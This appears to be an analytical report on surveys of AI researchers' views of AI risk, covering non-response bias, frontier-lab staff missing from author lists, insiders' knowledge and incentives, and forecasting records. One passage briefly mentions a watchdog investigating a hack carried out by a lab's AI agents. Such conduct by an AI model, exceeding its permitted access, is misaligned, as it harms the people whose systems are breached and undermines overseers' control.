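The form of the question affected the 2023 mean more than a year of news did. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% when respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, but 16.2% when the survey asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment. This may be partly because the first format makes people set aside probability for the good outcomes too. Also, only the first question told respondents to suppose that machines able to do every task would one day exist.

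### Who answers

Respondents in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, and about one in ten was a woman. Of those who answered the question about all tasks, 39% had done their undergraduate degree in Asia, 31% in Europe and 26% in North America.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, all chosen at random, to find out how the two groups differed.

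| Group | How its participation compared |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited |

Most groups responded at similar rates, according to the paper's abstract, but the gap for industry is large. If, for illustration, 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, then about 18% of respondents did, and roughly 10% of industry authors replied, compared with 17% of everyone else. Busy, well-paid people may find $50 less attractive than students do, and some employers may discourage staff from answering surveys, but the team did not test either explanation.

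In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and tended to have fewer citations. Two teams found this pattern independently, so it is probably a regular feature of surveys of published authors.

These imbalances distort the results only if the groups also hold different views. Citation count made little difference. Of respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had worked in their field for 20 years or more.

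Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but too few of them are on the list to change the totals much. The regional imbalance probably makes the forecast slightly later and less alarming than it would be with more respondents who had studied in Asia. Those respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than others did, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America.

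Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia. Getting replies from more of the industry authors on the list would therefore probably not have changed the median, unless those who didn't reply differed from those who did.

### Did unconcerned researchers stay away?

Public information can reveal a non-respondent's employer or citation count, but not their views on AI risk, and critics of the survey have focused on this gap. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently from those who did. Because 85% of the people invited did not respond, such a difference could matter a lot.

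Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a different objection from the commenter's. It criticised how the survey framed its questions about extinction, and that criticism would apply even if everyone invited had responded.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises what seems to be the opposite worry, that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both worries could be right, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful can be both excited and frightened by that prospect. Many respondents did give sizeable chances to both very good and very bad outcomes. Under either account, the surveys would be missing people who expect AI to matter less.

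In the FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025, Katja Grace responded to the charge of bias. She noted that 95% of people who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey reached the end, and that respondents answered nearly every question they saw. If unconcerned researchers found the subject objectionable, we would expect more of them to quit when they reached it. Grace also calculated that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was among the least concerned.

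Grace's defence relies on the low drop-out rate of one round. It is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished the survey. If the missing 27% had all been the least concerned, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers. That would put it below 5% if the answers were distributed as in 2023, when 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. Nothing suggests that this worst case happened, and people abandon surveys for many reasons.

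In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, about 15% of those who opened it. Grace thinks this caused little bias, if any, because these people could see at most three pages and only the third mentioned extinction. That seems reasonable, but if all 492 had answered and put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would have been about 49% instead of 58%.

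The names on the invitation could have hinted at the survey's subject, but they don't seem to have drawn responses from large numbers of safety-minded researchers. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the safety organisation MIRI, as well as no logo. Each drew a response rate of 8% or 9% before the reminders went out. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation varied too, but a large effect should still have shown up in the response rates.

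Grace's best evidence that worried respondents did not skew the results comes from people with little interest in the subject. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the topic had come up in a few conversations at most, gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because it worries them. Safety enthusiasts may well have replied more often than others, but the median is the same without them.

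The effect of their extra participation on other results is less clear, because the paper's figures conflict. On the extinction questions, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, only moderately above the rest. But in one table, 71% of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table puts the median for extremely bad outcomes at 5% in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The 71% also fits poorly with the overall result, in which 38% of all respondents gave at least 10%, because the two groups alone would account for nearly all of those people, leaving almost none among the roughly 970 others. The first table therefore probably contains an error. If it does not, interested people are far more worried than the medians suggest, and their over-participation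 would inflate the means and percentages.

Grace's comparison also cannot detect people who decline because they object to the survey itself. A researcher who thinks that talk of extinction is a distraction, or that nobody can forecast such things, may decline whatever the invitation says. Even the respondents who had thought little about the subject were willing to give an estimate. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link for people to explain why they were not taking part. Only 12 did, out of many thousands. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research: advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". People with these motives probably worry less about extinction than most, so their absence would tend to raise the survey's figures, but 12 replies are too few to show how common such people are.

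### How different would the silent majority have to be?

The importance of this uncertainty depends on the claim. Take the claim that the median author on the 2023 list put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Among respondents, who were 15% of those reached, 58% gave at least 5%. For the median of the whole list to fall below 5%, the share among non-respondents would have to be under about 49%:

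0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 49 ≈ 50

A difference of nine percentage points would be enough. This is quite conceivable, since all respondents differed by about that much from those with 20 or more years in their field. Zhang and colleagues also found a median of 2% with a similar sampling frame, which is another reason to treat the exact figure with caution.

The 2024 median of 10% is even more sensitive to non-response. The response rate was 10%, and 51% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or higher. If non-respondents were just over one percentage point less likely to give such an answer, the median for the whole list would fall below 10%. No survey of this kind can rule out a difference that small.

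Non-response is much less of a problem for a weaker claim, that at least one in ten authors on the list give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents did so, depending on the question. Even taking the lowest figure, the share across the whole list would be below one in ten only if no more than about 5% of non-respondents held this view, which would make them more than seven times less likely than respondents to hold it. The comparisons by sector, seniority, region and prior interest don't suggest a gap anywhere near that size.

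Grace and colleagues report a similar result from a 2022 survey of people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, in which 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Only about 5% of the target group took part, so that survey has the same weakness, but it would be odd for both surveys to show a large worried minority if almost no researchers were worried.

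Organisers could reduce the remaining doubt about whether unconcerned researchers stay away by offering some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect, as Grace suggests. If people who took part only because of the higher payment gave the same answers as everyone else, there would be much less reason to fear this bias. If they were less worried, the organisers would have a first estimate of its size.

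### Where better response rates stop helping

None of these measures can reach researchers who never published at the six venues. According to Portfolio.hu, the 2024 organisers thought that researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

For people in industry, the two problems can compound. If lab staff were half as likely as academics to appear on the list, and those listed replied at 60% of the academics' rate, lab staff would be only 30% as likely as academics to be among the respondents. The 60% is close to what ESPAI found for industry as a whole, but the one-half is a guess. Estimating it requires knowing who at the frontier labs still publishes.

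## Which lab staff does a list of published authors miss?

The organisers of ESPAI 2024 suspected that they had reached too few researchers at frontier companies, according to Portfolio.hu, which gives no figure for the gap. The concern seems to be fairly new. When AI Impacts listed the survey's most serious limitations in October 2025, it named inconsistent predictions, uncertainty about which bad outcomes respondents had in mind, and nonresponse, but not missing lab staff.

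ESPAI requires only one paper, so it leaves out someone who trains or tests the strongest models only if they publish nothing at any of the six venues for a whole year. This could happen for several reasons.

### Labs publish less than they did

Eastwood writes for the MIT Sloan School of Management that universities and companies split AI research fairly evenly until the early 2000s. Companies then took the lead because they had more computing power and data. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, companies offered academics higher pay to join and promised that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs. While that promise held, a survey organiser could probably find many of a company's researchers in a conference programme.

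The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AI companies less willing to publish their research. Semafor reported that by early 2024 the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. ESPAI 2024 drew its names from papers published in 2023, so its list reflects only the beginning of this change. A list made from 2025 papers would probably miss more lab staff.

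The companies' reasons are mostly commercial. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article for a Chinese science newspaper, quotes several AI researchers who were not surprised that AI start-ups publish so little. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed out that a drug company can patent a discovery and then publish it safely, whereas an AI company usually gains little by disclosing an advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the example of Google, which published a paper in 2017 on the architecture behind today's language models and patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid to use it.

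Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its report in November 2026, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. If Anthropic will not let outside evaluators publish such data, the employees who produced it are unlikely to present it at NeurIPS.

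Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that found the AI industry withholds key information. This is weaker evidence about the sampling frame, since a company can disclose little about its products and still let its staff publish on other subjects. A researcher who develops a secret training method may also write a conference paper with a former supervisor, and that one paper is enough to qualify for ESPAI's sample. The list is therefore most likely to miss people who work only on a lab's main models and have nothing else to publish.

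### Work that does not become a paper

Many lab employees would publish little even if their employer let them publish everything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a company report on how coding agents have changed its research, measures tasks such as launching and monitoring training runs and writing the code that runs finished models. This work is essential to building a frontier model, but machine-learning conferences look for new methods and findings, and an engineer who keeps a large training run going for two months may have neither.

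A list of published authors also tends to miss people who collect and clean training data, protect a model's files from theft, or do *red-teaming*, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before someone else does. It includes some evaluation staff, because a team that builds a new test for AI systems can often publish it. The team that runs the test on each new model before release usually can't publish that work, because the result is a routine measurement.

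Labs also publish a lot of research outside conferences. They describe new models in *system cards*, which report a model's abilities and safety test results, and they put other findings in blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face told 许 that start-ups prefer to publish this way because peer review can take months or years. OpenAI's report on research acceleration, for example, estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That result might have made a conference paper, but OpenAI published it on its website, so it doesn't add anyone to ESPAI's sampling frame.

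Some announcements are even less formal. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, tweeted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The tweet had more than 39 million views by 27 July, according to Hammersley (2026) in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*. An organiser using ESPAI's rule would not learn of Alpöge from the tweet. O'Donovan and colleagues, who drew their names from an online repository, would have picked up a preprint but not a tweet or a blog post.

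Survey organisers can't use a paper to find researchers if it names no people, even if it appeared at the right venue. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company. If labs did the same at machine-learning conferences, the effect could be large, because ESPAI counts every author equally. A paper written by 100 people would then add none of them to the list, instead of all 100.

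### Out-of-date employers

Up to two years passed between a 2023 paper's publication and its author's reply to ESPAI 2024, and people change jobs in that time. For example, a doctoral student may have joined Anthropic, or someone at Google may have left to start a company.

The delay doesn't always remove lab staff from the list. The former student is still on it because of a paper written at university. But if researchers took each author's employer from the paper, they would record this person's answer as academic. The invitation may also go to a university address that no longer works. Lab staff drop off the list altogether only if they joined a lab several years ago and have published nothing at the six venues since.

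A list of authors goes out of date faster when a lab is growing or reorganising. OpenAI reports that the working weeks its staff recorded on safety and alignment increased by 77% between January and September 2026. Part of the increase came from new hires and part from researchers who moved from other work. A survey that relied on papers from 2025 would miss some of these people and could put others in the wrong field.

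### Counting authors at the labs

A researcher measuring the gap would need to know how many technical staff a lab employs and how many of them are on the list. The available counts only approximate the second number.

In a student project, *ML Publication Trends*, Lodha (2025) analysed more than 38,000 papers from 2006 to 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of ESPAI's six venues. The records for ICML and ICLR began later than 2006. About 70–80% of the affiliations were academic. Google was the only company among the five leading contributors, alongside Stanford, MIT, Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon.

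These figures show that industry is well represented at the conferences, but they don't separate the frontier labs from the rest of industry. Lodha used a language model to sort the affiliations and told it to record DeepMind, Google Brain and Google Research all as "Google", so Google's total mixes people who build its most capable models with many who do not. Lodha also counted each link between an author and an institution, which means someone with ten papers counts at least ten times. Because the overall shares combine nearly two decades, they cannot show whether lab staff became rarer after 2022.

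Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis (2026) searched for papers and preprints from 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that had a company researcher as a main author. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers, Stanford professor finds* reports that 166 of the companies had none. In 2025, researchers at the 317 companies led about 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers.

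The team found that a company's value was barely correlated with the number of papers it published (0.017). A list of authors will therefore not necessarily include more people from the most highly valued companies. Output was also very concentrated, with 16 companies producing about 60% of the papers. OpenAI alone received 39% of citations, so its published work is influential even though few of its people publish regularly.

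The study found that only eight people at OpenAI had written five or more qualifying papers, while the company has about 4,500 employees. This 0.2% understates the share of OpenAI's researchers that a survey of published authors can reach. ESPAI requires only one paper, whether or not OpenAI led the work, and the 4,500 employees include lawyers, salespeople and others whom nobody would invite to a survey of AI researchers.

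In other respects the study favors the companies by counting publications that would not qualify their authors for ESPAI. A third of the 2,077 publications were preprints, and the peer-reviewed papers could have appeared in any journal or conference, not only those ESPAI samples from. The study covers only private companies, so it leaves out Google and Meta.

Grasso (2026) notes in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* that Chinese companies publish more consistently than American ones, whose main labs tend to keep the details of their best models to themselves. Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company with perhaps 2,300 to 3,000 employees, had as many authors with five papers as OpenAI did. If the same pattern holds among the companies that train the largest models, the lab staff on a publication list will include too many people from Chinese labs and too few from OpenAI or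 Anthropic. Combining all lab staff into one category would hide that imbalance.

### A rough estimate for OpenAI

The calculation below estimates what share of OpenAI's technical staff would appear on an ESPAI-style list made from 2025 papers. Only two inputs come from Herald Business, the 4,500 employees and the 1,988 company authors whom Loisel and colleagues identified across all 317 firms. The other inputs are guesses, and the three columns show how much the estimate depends on them.

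| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, as a share of 4,500 employees | 60% (2,700) | 50% (2,250) | 40% (1,800) |
| OpenAI's share of the 1,988 company authors | 5% (99) | 10% (199) | 25% (497) |
| Those with a 2025 paper at one of the six venues | 25% (25) | 33% (66) | 50% (249) |
| Staff who appear only on papers led by other institutions | 25 | 66 | 249 |
| Staff who published in 2025 and joined OpenAI afterwards | 3% of technical staff (81) | 8% (180) | 15% (270) |
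| Total on the list | 131 | 312 | 768 |
| **Share of technical staff on the list** | **5%** | **14%** | **43%** |

The fourth row is needed because Loisel and colleagues left out papers on which company staff were only minor authors. Its figure is based on the assumption that there are as many of these staff as there are people in the third row.

Under the middle column's guesses, the list would include about one in seven of OpenAI's technical staff. The high column's 43% comes from guesses that all raise this share, so the true figure is probably well below that. Even at 43%, the list would miss more than half of the technical staff.

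Recent recruits make up more than half of the total in both the low and middle columns. A list of published authors may therefore include OpenAI staff mainly because of papers they wrote elsewhere. If so, the staff it reaches have spent less time at OpenAI than their colleagues, and a change in the pace of hiring could affect coverage more than any change in the company's publication policy.

If one in ten of the 312 people in the middle column answered, the survey would have about 31 responses from OpenAI, or about 2% of a sample the size of ESPAI 2024's. Organisers could not conclude much about OpenAI from so few answers, and these would hardly affect the overall median.

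If about 28% of academic AI researchers published at one of the six venues in a given year, a figure of 14% for OpenAI would fit the guess that lab staff are half as likely as academics to be on ESPAI's list. The academic percentage is also unknown, and it depends on who counts as an academic AI researcher.

OpenAI could check most of these guesses. It already surveys its researchers about their use of coding agents, so it must have some way of listing them, and it could compare that list with the conference programmes. Outsiders could count the authors who gave OpenAI as their employer in each year's papers. That would show whether the number was falling, but they would still need to know the size of the technical staff and who had joined recently.

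### Lab staff who are on the list

Surveys such as ESPAI do include some lab staff. Google's prominence in Lodha's data suggests that many of its researchers still publish at the main conferences, and an estimate for Google DeepMind would probably be higher than the one for OpenAI.

Some lab staff may also be listed under another employer. Of the 1,988 company authors whom Loisel and colleagues found, 38% also had a post at a university or research institute, while about half worked only for their company. If a survey allows only one employer per person, it could easily count a professor as an academic even if she spends two days a week at a lab. The 38% covers AI companies of every kind, so the share at the frontier labs may be quite different.

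Safety researchers are probably easier to find through their publications than most of their colleagues. A lab has less commercial reason to keep secret a way to detect deception in a model than a cheaper way to train one, and it may want other companies to adopt the detection method. A lab may still withhold the results of tests on biological weapons or hacking because they are dangerous, but overall, people who study safety likely publish more often than people who work on training.

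They may also be more willing to answer. AI Impacts reports that members of the AI safety community are often enthusiastic about the survey, and that a few people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. Together, these tendencies could give safety researchers a much larger share of the replies from labs than they have of the labs' workforce. Suppose they make up 10% of a lab's technical staff, but are three times as likely as the others to be on the list and twice as likely to reply once invited. They would then provide 40% of that lab's responses:

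(0.1 × 3 × 2) / (0.1 × 3 × 2 + 0.9) = 0.4

The multipliers are invented, but they show why more replies from labs might not give a better picture of what lab staff think. In Field's survey, safety researchers were more worried than academics. If they are also more worried than their colleagues at the labs, the lab responses would exaggerate the concern inside the company. An organiser with 50 or 100 lab employees among the respondents would need to know their jobs as well as their employer.

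### The least visible groups

Some of the missing staff would be fairly easy to identify. Many researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic published at conferences before they joined, so an organiser who searched ten years of papers instead of one would find a good number of them, though their contact details would often be out of date. Adding preprints and technical reports with named authors would bring in others.

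Engineers who came from ordinary software jobs are much harder to find. They may run the computing clusters, build the data pipelines or write the code that serves a model to its users, and many have never written a research paper. Searching more years or more venues would not help. Security staff are similarly hard to find, and they have an extra reason to avoid attention because their names would help anyone trying to break into the lab.

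A few people who see a lab's work from the inside are not its employees. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it will give six METR employees access to its offices and researchers similar to what its own staff have. A survey of everyone Anthropic employs would miss them, and so would ESPAI unless they publish at one of the six venues.

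## Do lab staff know more, and can they speak freely?

A survey of published authors probably misses more than half of the technical staff at a lab like OpenAI. These staff work with systems that nobody outside the company has tried, which may make them better judges of where AI is heading. But their money, careers and friendships depend on the companies they would be judging.

### What staff can see

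In August 2026, Anthropic described Model 2, an internal system that its staff used heavily for coding, running AI agents and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That autumn, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Outsiders who read the proof could not try the model.

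Staff also see what fails. Companies rarely announce a disappointing training run or an idea they dropped after a month, so outsiders judge progress mostly from successes. Staff can also see how much of the lab's research is already done by AI. OpenAI has published some figures on this, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on the subject.

Some knowledge would stay inside the labs even if they published everything. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. If training a frontier model takes similar unwritten skill, an academic who reads every technical report may still misjudge which problems are hard in practice.

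Collins and Robert Evans later distinguished two kinds of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). People with *contributory* expertise can do the work themselves, while people with *interactional* expertise cannot, but have talked with those who do it long enough to discuss it competently. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, seems to fit the second description. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, but led the team that documented what OpenAI's models do and what risks they pose. A survey that invited only published authors or engineers would miss people like him.

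Both kinds of expertise are specific to one practice. Someone who trains language models for years learns little from it about hospitals or labour markets, so the case for asking lab staff is stronger for some questions than for others.

### Which questions inside knowledge helps with

Lab staff have their clearest advantage in knowing what AI can do now, but it lasts only until a company releases its models and anyone can test them. AI Impacts took a long time to publish its 2024 results, and much of what lab staff had known about unreleased models probably became public in the meantime. Outsiders may even know more than lab staff about how a released model performs in a law firm or a factory.

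Lab staff know which training runs are planned, how much computing power each will get and how the early results look. This should help them forecast the pace of progress over the next year or so, but it should help less the further ahead they forecast, because labs have not yet planned their training runs for, say, 2035.

Judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate mostly requires inside knowledge. Staff know which tests the company ran, which it skipped and whether its monitoring catches anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Robinson, whose team wrote the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, said the companies were not being nearly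 careful enough. His criticism does not depend on the most extreme forecasts, since he is not especially worried about extinction, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

Employees have an incentive to praise their own company's safeguards, so their criticism deserves more weight than their praise. Employees who see the same evidence can still disagree about what to do. Daily Sabah reports that some insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

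Inside knowledge helps much less with the long-run risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, according to the Czech technology site Smartmania. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what probability he gave to literal extinction, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). All three have worked inside frontier labs, so access alone evidently doesn't settle the question. The risk depends on how systems that don't yet exist will behave and how governments will respond to them. Staff would be among the first to learn if today's models were getting harder to control, but that is only one part of the estimate.

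Lab staff have no obvious advantage in judging AI's social effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. That didn't happen, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation. Cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and he had based his idea of the profession on one former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. "I didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do," he said. He was partly right about the technology, since by his count US regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans.

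Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, makes a similar point about the whole industry. He accepts that people who expected AI to improve very fast were right, but says this does not show they are right that it will transform the world. Someone who wants to know how AI will affect jobs should probably also ask economists and the people who do those jobs.

### Money, loyalty and fear

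In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that a layperson choosing between disagreeing experts look at the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, their qualifications and assessments, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Lab staff's arguments are unusually hard to check because much of the evidence is secret.

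Jacob Coxon's resignation shows how hard it is to check warnings from lab staff. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that AI developers sincerely thought the technology might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took his warning and those of two colleagues seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Fortune (2026) also asked for more specifics from researchers like Coxon. Readers who can't check the evidence have to judge such warnings more by what the speaker stands to gain and by past forecasts.

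Critics quoted by Axios say the labs exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Coxon's resignation fits poorly with that theory, because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He did still have a financial interest through his equity in OpenAI. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI and was prepared to give up millions of dollars of equity in the company as a result, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours.

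Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. A promise to give up money is weaker evidence of sincerity. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, and Zeteo asked whether he would still do so once Anthropic went public.

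It is also unclear whether equity would lead someone to overstate or understate danger. A frightening forecast can make a product look powerful, but it can also lead to regulation that lowers the company's value. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share offering, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Companies include such warnings partly for legal protection, so the warning is weak evidence of what the staff believe.

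Fear of their employer more clearly discourages staff from speaking. In 2020, MIT Technology Review's *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* reported that many current and former staff would speak only anonymously, because they lacked permission or feared retaliation. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* (Burga, 2024) covered a public letter in which a group from the two companies warned about advanced AI.

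In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called these reasons pretexts. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of a hack by OpenAI's agents, and said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR.

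For a survey, what the remaining staff believe matters more than who was right. Wang thought the message to them was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Shortly before he was fired, Korbak wrote that he was very happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did (post reproduced in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

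Staff seem fairly free to give an opinion about extinction, although their inside knowledge helps little with that question. While at OpenAI, Balesni publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, and Evan Hubinger said much the same at Anthropic. Staff know more about their lab's safeguards, but describing a failed test or a weakness in a safeguard is much riskier for them.

A survey could avoid part of this problem, because a probability can reflect secret information without revealing it. An engineer who has seen disappointing results from a training run can give a later date for human-level AI without mentioning the run. This works only if respondents trust the organisers to protect them and their employers don't treat the forecasts themselves as confidential.

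### Who joins and who leaves

Labs tend to attract people who already expect rapid progress. OpenAI's staff used to vote every year, mostly for fun, on when AGI would arrive. In 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that half of them thought it likely within 15 years, by about 2035. In ESPAI's 2016 and 2022 rounds, the published authors' 50% date for AI being able to do all tasks was about 2060. The questions differed, but wording alone can't easily explain a gap of about 25 years. OpenAI was only four years old, so many of its staff had probably joined because they already expected AGI soon.

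The view may still be right. By 2024 the authors' date had moved to 2042, most of the way to the date from the OpenAI vote. Hiring can bring together people who are right for good reasons, but their agreement is weak evidence because people who disagreed were less likely to apply.

People also leave labs because of their views. By May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. One of them, Jan Leike, appears among Anthropic's signatories to a 2026 open letter. His move would have removed his opinion from a survey of OpenAI alone and added it to a survey of Anthropic. In a comparison of the two labs, differences caused by such moves would look like differences in what staff had learned at work.

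Staff can also absorb their colleagues' assumptions. Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 doubtful of both the enthusiasts and the people predicting doom, and left unable to dismiss the arguments for catastrophic risk. What he saw there may have changed his mind, but Talking Points Memo points out that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without taking on many of its assumptions.

Many employees see only part of a lab's work. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company was becoming more siloed before she left in 2024. An engineer who works on data pipelines may never have seen the results of a test for deception, and would then be not much better informed about safeguards than an outsider. To account for this, organisers could ask respondents what they have worked on.

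These pressures would not all distort a survey in the same direction.

| Pressure | Likely effect on forecasts of progress | Likely effect on stated danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and equity | Faster progress | Unclear, since danger can suggest a powerful product or invite regulation |
| Loyalty | Small | Lower for the respondent's own lab, perhaps higher for its rivals |
| Confidentiality and fear of identification | Vaguer answers | Lower, especially about the employer's safeguards |
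| Hiring of believers in rapid progress | Faster progress | Higher where staff joined because they feared AI, lower elsewhere |
| Departure of worried staff | Unclear | Lower among those who stay |
| Seeing only part of the work | Less accurate, in either direction | Less accurate, in either direction |

Pay and hiring probably lead lab staff to predict progress sooner than it will happen. Their effects on estimates of danger might or might not largely cancel out, so nobody can correct those estimates simply by assuming that lab staff exaggerate.

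### Who has forecast AI well?

Past forecasts offer a way to test these arguments. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

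Some of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters on several questions, but still greatly underestimated it on some of them. Another survey, which covered a shorter period, was much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity test where AI scored 20 points higher than expected.

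| Forecast | Made by | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Published authors in ESPAI 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
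| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | Survey scored by Epoch AI | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, at the end of 2025 | Survey scored by Epoch AI | 60% | 72.6% |

Todd's ranking fits the idea that being close to the work helps people predict its pace. But company leaders are not a sample of their staff. They are few, and they speak in public, with investors listening. They also decide what the company will try to build, so some of their forecasts are partly plans. Many of them lead successful AI companies because they bet early on rapid progress, and progress was rapid during the 18 months Todd considered.

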